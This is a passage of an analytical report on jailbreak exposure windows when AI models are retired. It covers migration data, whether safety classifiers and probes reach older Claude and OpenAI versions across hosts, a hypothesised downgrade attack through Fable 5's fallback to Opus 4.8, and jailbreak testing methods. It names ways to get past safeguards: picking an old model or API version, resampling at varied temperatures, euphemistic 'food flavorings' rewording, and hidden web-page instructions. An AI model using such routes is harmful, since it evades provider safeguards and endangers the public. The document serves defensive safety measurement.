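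The biggest limitation is that the study excluded commits made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement. Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4's retirement in April 2026, more than six months after releasing its successor, Sonnet 4.5, so developers who switched as soon as Sonnet 4.5 came out aren't in the study. The search terms also tend to miss people who upgraded to get a better model, since they had no reason to write "deprecated" in the commit message. The 82% therefore describes people who were still on the old version when its retirement was near, and doesn't measure how many had already left.

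The study also leaves out projects that never migrated, which biases it in the opposite direction. An abandoned application stays on the old model until that model is shut down, though it may have no users left to attack it.

Many of the late commits don't look like emergency repairs. Among genuine migrations after shutdown, the coders classed 40% as repairs to something in production, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Multiplying 40% by 82% suggests that only about a third of all migrations were clearly repairs made after the model was shut down. The true share is probably higher, since developers don't always describe the fault. But some developers had surely stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later. Others may still have been using it through another host. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was due to stay on Bedrock for a year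 after Anthropic retired it, but Kim dated every shutdown by the maker's schedule.

A commit also counts the same whether the application has one user or a million. Kim found no link between timing and a project's stars (bookmarks from other users), but stars are a poor measure of traffic, and the sample doesn't include private company code.

If developers wait for requests to fail, each shutdown should set off a burst of repairs. This happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1. In the week after each shutdown, there were 25 times as many commits as in an average week of the previous two months. After Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026, commits rose to only 1.3 times the earlier average. They had held steady at 23 to 29 a week since February, dipping only slightly in March when Google postponed the shutdown by two months.

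Kim suggests that Google may have withdrawn the model gradually, or that the projects in the sample depended on it less. A study of OpenRouter, a *gateway* that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, gives some support to the second explanation. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month they first tried a model and counted how many came back. About 40% of the May 2025 group for Claude Sonnet 4 were still active in the fifth month, while every group for Gemini 2.0 Flash had poor retention. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the most heavily used models on the gateway, so many applications could still have been running on it.

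The flat line may also be partly an artifact. Kim's weekly counts appear to be raw matches, and the share of Google matches that were genuine doubled from 24% before shutdown to 48% after. If that share changed at the shutdown rather than gradually, a steady 26 matches a week would mean that genuine migrations rose from about 6 a week to about 12. Kim also kept only the first 200 to 300 results for each search and period, which would undercount any burst, and names Gemini 2.0 Flash as the retirement most likely to be affected. The flat line is weak evidence that customers left without waiting for the deadline.

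### Usage data from 2025 and 2026

Usage data can show the early departures that Kim's search left out, and on some platforms they are fast. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* covers more than 200,000 teams that send requests through the company's gateway. By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already handled most of the Sonnet family's tokens on the gateway, three months before Anthropic announced Sonnet 4's retirement. Sonnet 4.6 then took most of the family's tokens in its first full month, although the older versions were still available. According to the July 2026 index, GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took 76% of its family's tokens for June in barely two weeks on the market.

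By contrast, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that many organizations were still using older models. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, counted how many of its customers' organizations used each model in March 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was in use at 19% of them and GPT-4o at 22%, about the same as the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-4o, whose remaining snapshots date from 2024, was still the most common model in the requests Datadog examined.

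Datadog and Vercel measure different things, so both can be right. An organization that moves its busiest product to a new model but keeps three small products on the old one has moved most of its tokens, yet Datadog still counts it as a user of the old model. Vercel's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, and Datadog's customers use cloud services more than most companies do.

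An old model's falling share of token volume can also exaggerate how many customers have left. Token volume on Vercel's gateway grew 29% in June 2026. At that rate, total volume would reach 4.6 times its starting level in six months, and an old model's share would fall by 78% even if every customer kept using it as much as before.

Some customers go back to the older model. Augment Code's *Developers are choosing older AI models* reports that in the week after Sonnet 4.5 came out, its share of daily requests in the company's coding tool fell from 66% to 52%, while Sonnet 4's rose from 23% to 37%. One week in one product is too little to establish a trend, and some of the early requests probably came from people trying out the new model. Still, this example shows that use of an old version can rise after its successor appears.

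API usage of an old model has to be measured separately from chat app usage, because the two can differ widely. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reported in January 2026 that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day. Two months later, more than a fifth of the organizations in Datadog's data were using it. Most people in a chat app use the company's default model, while a pinned application stays on the version its developer specified.

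The GitHub evidence and the usage data are consistent if some customers switch to new releases within weeks, long before any deprecation, while others stay until the shutdown or close to it. Use of an old version would then fall quickly at first, level off, and drop to zero on the retirement date. The level at which use settles probably varies a lot between models and hosts, and no public source shows it for all of a provider's customers.

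### Drawing a remaining-use curve

A host can use its request logs to measure how quickly customers leave an old version. A *remaining-use curve* shows the share of the version's original use that remains at each point after a fix. It is defined as *R*(*t*) = *U*(*t*) / *U*(0), where *U*(*t*) is the use in week *t* and *U*(0) is the average weekly use in the month before the fix. The curve resembles the survival curves that researchers draw for unpatched computers, but it can rise when customers return.

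The choice of unit matters most. Suppose a provider fixes a jailbreak in its new version and retires the old one 26 weeks later. These invented figures show what its logs might contain for the old version:

| Weeks after the fix | Requests that week | Accounts using it | Requests left | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 million | 700 | 30% | 70% |
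| 12 | 1.5 million | 500 | 15% | 50% |
| 25 | 1.2 million | 450 | 12% | 45% |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Just before retirement, the provider could accurately report either that 88% of requests had left the old version or that 45% of accounts were still using it. For attacks on applications, it is usually better to count the separate applications that accept text from outsiders, weighted by how much harm each could do. Hosts seldom know how many there are, so they may have to count API keys (the passwords that applications use to identify themselves) and investigate the most heavily used ones individually. Neither percentage helps much with misuse by customers, since a customer needs only one account to misuse the old version.

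The count should use absolute numbers, because an old version's share also falls when use of other models grows. It should identify the model by the snapshot that answered, not the name in the request, since aliases and redirects can hide a change of model. It should include fine-tuned versions and exclude failed requests, because applications can keep calling a retired model for weeks. In one of Kim's cases, a dog-breed identification program hid the error and identified every dog as a golden retriever. Counting accounts over four-week periods is safer than counting them weekly, because an account that runs a job once a month will seem to have left in most weeks.

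One curve per host isn't enough for an overall estimate, because a customer who switches from Anthropic's API to Bedrock but keeps using the same snapshot disappears from Anthropic's log without leaving the old version. A second curve covering only the accounts that were using the version when the fix came out also helps. The gap between it and the curve for all accounts shows how many new customers have started using a version with a known weakness.

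These measurements don't require reading anyone's prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues worked from records that held the time, model, host and token counts for each request, but no text. Outsiders can roughly track an old version's use on one gateway, OpenRouter, which publishes daily token totals for its 50 most-used models and a combined total for the rest. Once the version drops out of the top 50, outsiders can no longer track it separately, though its use may be far from zero. The totals also don't show how many customers remain, because OpenRouter's rankings count tokens and requests, not users.

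Commit dates can't replace these logs. A commit shows when a developer edited the code, which may be days before the new version reaches users, or long after the application last ran. Many changes leave no commit at all, including Microsoft's automatic upgrades, which were due to start on March 9, 2026 for standard GPT-4o deployments, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Customers of Make, a service for building automated workflows without programming, could also switch without a commit, by choosing another model from a menu. Make let existing workflows run on two deprecated OpenAI models until August 10, 2026. Most importantly, commits can't show what share of applications has moved, because they don't count the ones still running on the old version, which are the ones an attacker can reach.

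## Checking whether a fix covers the old version

An old version with open routes and many users can still be safe from a particular jailbreak if the provider has applied the fix to it as well. How hard that is depends mainly on where in the system the fix is made.

| Where the fix sits | Can the provider backport it? | Who must act on a partner's cloud | Evidence that it reached the old version |
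|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only by issuing a new snapshot | The provider supplies the snapshot and the host loads it | A new snapshot name |
| System prompt | Yes, in its own apps | Whoever writes the prompt, usually the customer | The text of the prompt |
| Classifiers | Usually, with some retuning | The provider supplies the classifier; the host may have to install it | A classifier block on that version and host |
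| API features | Yes | Whoever runs the API | An error when a request to the old version uses the feature |
| Account checks | Yes | Whoever holds the customer's account | Rules that name the version, and a test account that fails the check |
| Later monitoring | Yes, if someone keeps the traffic | Whoever holds the logs | An alert after a planted test |

A fix in the weights is the easiest to check, because a snapshot from before the fix lacks it on every host. Safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers, can change while the model's name stays the same, though perhaps not for every version. Anthropic no longer updates models that it labels Legacy. Their weights weren't changing anyway, so the updates that stop may include new classifiers. If so, customers could still use a Legacy model after it stopped getting new protection. Anthropic doesn't say what it counts as an update, and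 no model on its list had Legacy status at the start of December 2026.

The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. A provider can add a warning about a new jailbreak to the system prompt in its own chat app within minutes, for every version the app offers. On the API, the developer usually writes the system prompt, so a developer who wants the harmful answer can leave the warning out. Showing that a fix works in the chat app is therefore poor evidence that it works on the API.

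### A change to new models or to the API

Anthropic restricted its sampling parameters in two steps, and only the second covered older models. These parameters (temperature, top_p and top_k) control how random a model's choice of words is. An attacker can use them to send one forbidden request many times at different settings and keep the rare answer that gets through. Starting with Claude 4.7, Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request sets any value but the default, but this change didn't affect older models. API version 2026-10-21 then removed the parameters for every model, so a request that sets a temperature fails even if it names Opus 4.6.

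The later change covers only requests that use the new API version, so it isn't a complete backport. The older models still accept the parameters under earlier API versions. While those versions work, a misuser can choose an old API version as easily as an old model. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to withdraw the earlier versions or change how they behave. Its notice doesn't mention partner-run clouds, and it gives a different reason for removing the parameters, which is that they no longer apply to current models.

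### Account checks and monitoring

Account checks vary by host. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts some of its cybersecurity blocks for security professionals who apply. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, customers could apply through Microsoft Foundry but not through Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, so those two hosts were stricter. An approval applies only to one organization's account. A ban may be similarly limited, because someone Anthropic bans from its API may still have an Amazon account.

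Exemptions also leave gaps on versions that a fix does cover. Under the protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, vetted organizations can use the model without some classifier blocks. A new classifier may not block requests from those accounts, including requests made with a stolen key.

Monitoring after the fact doesn't block a harmful answer, but it can lead to a ban or a better classifier. It works only if someone stores the traffic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, reported that the company was now keeping 30 days of all customer traffic to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic can't be doing this for every model, since it says Opus 5 is compatible with "Zero Data Retention", an arrangement in which it doesn't store a customer's traffic.

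Fable 5.1 is one of the Covered Models, which AWS (2026) says are subject to additional rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers use them. An older model outside this category may get much less monitoring, especially on Bedrock. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock's whole value before Fable 5 was that it stood between customers and model makers and kept the makers from using customers' data. If so, only Amazon could look for misuse of an old Claude model there.

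### Which Claude and OpenAI versions have classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented classifiers are part of *ASL-3*, a set of stricter protections against theft of a model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these protections, in May 2025. The classifiers, called *Constitutional Classifiers*, are language models that check prompts and responses as they arrive and block those that break a written set of rules. They initially covered only biological weapons. A model's release date is a poor guide to whether it has these protections, because Claude Sonnet 4 came out at the same time as Opus 4 but stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* noted.

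The table below combines information from Anthropic's ASL-3 reports, research and help pages. "Unclear" means that those documents don't give a definite answer. Each model's system card, the safety document a company publishes at launch, may contain some of the missing information.

| Claude version | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | ASL-3 not required; classifiers used in a bug bounty | Unclear |
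| Opus 4 | Constitutional Classifiers from launch | Unclear |
| Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 at launch | Unclear |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Constitutional Classifiers built for it | Unclear |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Unclear | Probably weaker than on Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 4.7, Sonnet 5 | Unclear | Blocks high-risk requests |
| Opus 4.8 | Has safeguards, with few details | Blocks high-risk requests |
| Opus 5 | Similar to Opus 4.8 | Blocks high-risk requests |
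| Opus 5.5 | Similar to Fable 5 | Blocks high-risk requests |
| Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Blocks most professional research | Blocks high-risk requests and some routine ones |

The entry for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 is an inference. Anthropic says on its help page that Opus and Sonnet models have cyber safeguards, but doesn't name versions. However, it also says that the program that lifts those blocks covered only Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5 until October 2026. A security practitioner also warned on the blog jcmunera.pages.dev that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that had worked on Opus 4.6. Both 4.6 models are still active, so if the inference is right, a customer can avoid the newer blocks by changing the model name.

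It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's fixes cover its older models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's biology safeguard as two classifiers in sequence. A fast one decides whether a conversation is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that are. The description doesn't name the models this safeguard protects. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, have found attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and helped OpenAI fix them, but their account doesn't mention older models.

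It is unclear whether the biology classifiers screen requests to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which stay on OpenAI's API until January 2027, and whether the classifiers run on Microsoft Foundry and Bedrock. It is also unclear which versions have cyber safeguards. An inventory should list these as unknown until OpenAI or the host confirms them, and the confirmation should name the snapshot, the host and the kind of harm.

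The kind of harm matters because a classifier for one subject does little for the others. Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures aren't meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or any harm outside those four kinds of weapon. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's testing, Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to get biological misuse past one model's safeguards and about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. The latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. He had seen much less progress in the safeguards of models whose weights an attacker can modify directly.

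Davies acknowledged that hours of effort are a rough measure, and his team eventually broke every model it tried. He attributed the improvement mainly to companies' targeted investment in classifiers and extra training, and little of it to greater model capability. An old version therefore doesn't get safer as the field advances unless its provider spends money on it.

### Coverage on other companies' clouds

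In 2025, Anthropic said that its ASL-3 classifiers were consistent across all the environments where customers could use Opus 4, including those of other companies. It said that monitoring and rapid fixes also reached all of them, with "some technical implementation differences" that it didn't describe. The companion *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) promised an inventory of models on each product surface and continuing tests for differences between surfaces. The report doesn't include the inventory, which would answer most of this section's questions. AWS tells Bedrock customers to expect refusals from Fable 5's cyber and biology classifiers, which independently confirms that those classifiers run on Bedrock.

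An update can reach some hosts later than others. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in its own apps and on its main API. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry were "to follow". The page still had that wording in September, so either the delay lasted weeks or nobody updated the page. Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS, so the delay wasn't limited to clouds that partners run.

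This delay was inconvenient but not dangerous, because the update made the classifier less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut the number of biology requests diverted to another model by about 85%. An urgent fix would probably get priority. But if it reached the hosts in the same order, the exposure window would close on different days on different clouds, and Anthropic could truthfully say "we have updated the classifier" while some of them were still exposed.

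An outsider can sometimes test for a classifier. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when one of the company's classifiers blocks a request, the API returns a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A model that declines because of its training writes its refusal as ordinary text. The test doesn't require a dangerous request, since Fable 5's biology classifier also blocks many legitimate questions about virology. Sending one such question to the same model version on each host would show where the classifier is running, though not whether each host has the latest classifier.

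The test is less reliable on old models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's list of six models with classifiers that return this signal didn't include Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says that model has its own safety systems. A missing signal may therefore mean only that the older system reports its blocks differently. Some safeguards also give no sign that they acted. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers to some questions about AI development. Anthropic agreed to make it visible the next day after researchers complained. Until then, a tester could easily have mistaken the safeguard for a lack of ability.

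### Why a classifier may work less well on an old model

Anthropic's tests show that a new classifier can run in front of an older model. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic held a bug bounty in which the new ASL-3 classifiers guarded Sonnet 3.7, and it ran some of its automated tests on responses from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later compared one classifier system on Opus 4 with another on Sonnet 3.7. They thought the difference in models mattered little because earlier work had found that overall robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

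That applies to *external classifiers*, which are separate models that read text. Anthropic's newer system, which needs less compute, also uses a *probe*, which reads the guarded model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. The probe's basic formula is *p* = σ(*W*·*ψ* + *b*), where *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the conversation is harmful. Another model has different activations, so the *W* learned on Sonnet 4.5 is of little or no use on Sonnet 4. Backporting the probe means training a new one for each old version, and whoever runs that version's servers must give the new probe access to the activations.

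The probe also reduces the computing power the system needs, because it checks every conversation and sends only about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system uses 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous classifiers, compared with 27.8% for a similar system without a probe. A provider that didn't want to train a probe for an old model would therefore need about eight times as much computing power to protect it. This matters most for small models. Running a classifier the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 on every conversation adds modestly to the cost of running a large model, but it could nearly double the cost of running an old Haiku. It could also slow down an application whose developer chose that model for its speed.

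Old models can also fail in ways that the classifier's training data doesn't cover. In one attack, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which hid the meaning from a classifier that read only the response. Classifiers that read the prompt and response together are better at catching this. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Two related attacks cut Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A weaker old model might perform too poorly under these attacks to be useful, which would make them less of a concern. But it might also comply with a simple role-play that current models refuse, and data collected from current models may contain few examples of that attack.

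Differences in format cause similar problems. An older model may write a dangerous procedure as one long paragraph where a newer one writes numbered steps, and a classifier trained on the newer style may miss it. If the provider lowers the classifier's threshold to catch these responses, it will also block more harmless requests. A fair test uses jailbreak responses from the old version and measures both missed attacks and blocked harmless requests on that version.

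The generation of classifier on an old version also matters. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on Anthropic's previous system, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the newest. The new rate is just over a quarter of the old one, but it is based on a single discovery. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. Anthropic built the new system for Sonnet 4.5 and tried it on real traffic in December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that the classifier scores requests without blocking them. The paper doesn't give the date when the system began to protect customers.

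### How quickly a provider can update a classifier

In 2024, Peng and co-authors proposed a quick way to respond to a new jailbreak. A language model writes many variations on a few observed examples, and the provider trains a classifier on those variations. Anthropic adopted the method for ASL-3 and tested it on about 16,000 of its red-teaming prompts, split by date. According to Anthropic, training on variations of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

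The later prompts came from the same red-teaming program, so they probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attack would. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on a set of biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in one to ten days, but said those exposing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. On that basis, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The prediction applies only to models with the ASL-3 safeguards. A public jailbreak could stay available on an old version without them until that version is retired.

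Two papers from August 2026 automate more of the process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a system that the security company Sangfor uses for its customers. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and forums, and write a description of each with at least 30 examples. One AI agent turns these into training data for the classifier, and another checks the data. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* describes a system that uses written rules instead. If an unfamiliar type of attack gets an unsafe response, an agent writes a rule and a label for the attack, which the system can apply to later requests.

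A provider could probably copy written rules to an old version more easily than it could copy a probe. But both systems learn only from attacks that somebody has noticed. If the provider watches only its current model, a jailbreak that works only on the old one won't lead to an update.

The best-documented recent case is Fable 5. Amazon researchers found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted its export, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Nobody could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 during the suspension. The 18 days included a review with the government, so they don't measure how long the classifier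 took to build.

The fix didn't extend to the older models. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 could all produce the same exploit demonstration. It considered producing the demonstration routine defensive work and blocked it on Fable 5 as a precaution. That judgment may well be reasonable, but it means the 99% figure covers only one model and doesn't measure whether a customer can get the same output from another.

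### Fable 5's fallback to an older model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older model that serves as a safeguard because it is less capable and can do less harm. Flagged biology requests also went there at launch but now go to Opus 5. Anthropic said at launch that this *fallback* would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. The user still gets an answer in most cases, so Anthropic can make its classifiers very cautious without making Fable 5 useless for ordinary work.

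The arrangement makes Opus 4.8's protections part of Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that defeats Opus 4.8's safeguards can therefore affect requests that customers sent to Fable 5, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, even if the model they chose would have resisted it.

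The fallback adds little risk of customer misuse, because anyone with an account can ask Opus 4.8 directly. But if a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer on the API, the fallback model continues from the text Fable 5 has already written. This might give an attacker a better start than Opus 4.8 could have produced alone, though the classifier is meant to stop Fable 5 before it writes anything dangerous.

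Attacks on applications are more of a concern. Anthropic's classifiers check everything that Fable 5 reads, including web pages and files, so an outsider could trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8 by putting text about exploits in a web page. Instructions hidden in the same page might then work on Opus 4.8 when they wouldn't have worked on Fable 5. Security engineers call forcing a system onto an older, weaker option a *downgrade attack*. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. On the API, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. This attack is inferred from how the fallback works, and nobody has reported one.

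The fallback also differs between hosts. It is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to turn it on. Anthropic offers automatic fallback on its own API and on the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* described Fable 5 as falling back to Opus 4.8 automatically, but AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes Bedrock customers receiving a refusal and retrying on another model themselves. The second document is technical documentation, so it is the better guide to what a Bedrock application does.

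These differences can distort a comparison between hosts. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns users of its testing software that the fallback setting has no effect on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The same test script could therefore measure Fable 5 together with Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's API, but Fable 5 alone on Bedrock. Each response includes the name of the model that answered, which testers should record for every request. Anyone testing Fable 5's cyber safeguards should also send the same attacks directly to Opus 4.8, and repeat this whenever Anthropic changes the fallback model.

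## Testing whether the old version is weaker

Documents can show that an old version lacks a fix, but only a test can show how much that matters. A tester starts with the jailbreak that the provider fixed and runs it on the old version through every open route, along with some rewordings in case the provider blocked only the exact text. If the jailbreak works through any route, the exposure window is open there. It is harder to find out whether the old version is weaker in general, because that also depends on attacks nobody has reported yet.

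### A paired test

A paired test sends the same harmful requests to the old and new versions, with the same attacks, number of attempts, settings and judges. An invented test of 500 requests might give this result:

| | New version gives the harmful answer | New version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Old version gives the harmful answer | 20 | 45 |
| Old version doesn't | 15 | 420 |

The old version gave harmful answers to 65 requests (13%) and the new one to 35 (7%). If the two were equally weak, the 60 requests that got a harmful answer from only one version would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen less than once in a thousand tests. The old version is therefore weaker on these requests. But upgrading would also introduce harmful answers to 15 requests that the old version handled safely, which the two percentages don't show. Because a model's answers vary between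 attempts, a few requests would get a harmful answer in only one of two runs of the same model, and running the old version twice shows how many.

The number of attempts can matter more than the version. If an attack has probability *p* of working on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that chance is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods, cited in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first method was scored on the best of 392 answers per request and the second on a single answer. Allowing many attempts is realistic for customer misuse, since a customer can keep trying until the host bans the account. Allowing one attempt is more realistic for an attack on an application that reads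 a hidden instruction once.

Most testers use another AI model as the judge, and its mistakes can make two versions look different when they are equally vulnerable. If the true attack success rate is *α*, the measured rate is on average TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem could occur if the old version writes in a different style from the new one. Testers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version separately.

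The choice of judge also has a large effect on the measured attack success rate. In *JailMeter* (2026), one established judging method detected only 26% of the successful jailbreaks in a set of answers. Another detected 99%, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which compared models of different sizes, judges agreed less as attack success rates rose, so the rate for the weaker version may also be less certain.

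The requests used in the test have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from one study and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. If a provider trains its new version to stop refusing such requests, a test that includes them will make the new version look weaker than the old one.

Settings are hard to match exactly between versions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) notes that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. An old version may not offer the same reasoning levels as the new one, or it may accept settings that the new one rejects, as older Claude models do with temperature. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with matched settings and once with the settings an attacker would choose on each version. The second run is the better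 guide to customer misuse.

Both versions need testing in the same week and on the same host, because a provider can change its classifiers at any time. Scores from the old version's launch can't replace a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the latest versions of earlier models for its comparisons and warns that their scores may differ from those published at launch. Comparing scores from two editions of a benchmark is even less reliable. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. It warns against reading the fall as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

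### Known attacks and attacks that adapt

A tester can run a fixed catalogue of known attacks to measure how many still work. The tester can also use adaptive attacks, in which a second AI model rewrites the prompt based on the target's refusals. Adaptive attacks give a better idea of what a persistent attacker could get.

A catalogue of attacks tends to favor the new version, because the attacks in it worked on some earlier model and the provider may have trained the new one against them. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that check whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards still cover every jailbreak from earlier rounds of testing. A model that passes should do well against a catalogue even if it has new weaknesses. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks before using them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording.

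A catalogue of attacks built on one version can also miss the attacks that work best on another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models that had all received the same kind of safety training. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training), but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed a quarter of the time on a model from a separate run.

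These models had at most a billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell. Still, outsiders usually can't tell whether a new version comes from the same pretraining run as the old one, so they can't assume that both have the same weak points. A catalogue is right for checking whether a fix reached an old version, or whether an old jailbreak has started working again. Testing whether one version is weaker overall requires adaptive attacks as well.

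The best-known counts of how many catalogued jailbreaks work on each Claude model come from 0DIN, a bug bounty program that pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole catalogue against each new model at launch. In June, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. On these counts, someone who wants to misuse Claude has 43% more known jailbreaks available on Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.8.

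Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is, which harmful requests were used or how often an attack had to succeed to be counted, so readers can't convert the counts into attack success rates. The catalogue has probably grown over time, in which case the later models were tested against more attacks. 0DIN promotes its own scanning product in the same post, which gives it a reason to stress that old jailbreaks keep working.

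The count for Fable 5 is the least comparable. Testing ended early because Anthropic suspended the model, and Hall expected the number to rise. The Opus counts may include jailbreaks that researchers found in the weeks after launch, in which case those counts had longer to grow. Fable 5 also belongs to a different product tier and has stricter classifiers. The fall from 130 to 91 is therefore better evidence of the effect of an ordinary upgrade than the fall from 91 to 11.

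### The AI4I study

By contrast, an adaptive test of three Claude models found that the newest was the easiest to break. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). All three models received the same 7,826 harmful requests, in ten categories, through the same gateway.

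Two types of attack ran in full on all three models. In *tree search*, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and builds on them. In *persuasion*, it rewrites the request only once, for example by appealing to authority. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
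| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Each rate in the first row comes from 15,652 attempts, so chance explains little of the difference. The judging rule matters more. One model scored the answers during the attack, and Franco sent those it flagged to five judges from five companies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges called the answer harmful. One judge called only 20% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four each called 58% to 67% harmful, so for most flagged answers those four all had to agree.

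Fable 5 was the most robust model under every rule Franco tried. Fable 5.1 was the weakest when three or more judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was slightly weaker when one or two were enough. The judges never saw answers that the first model missed, so the true rates are probably higher. People checked only a small sample of the results. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with something like a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content, so a judge who read only the opening would have marked them as safe.

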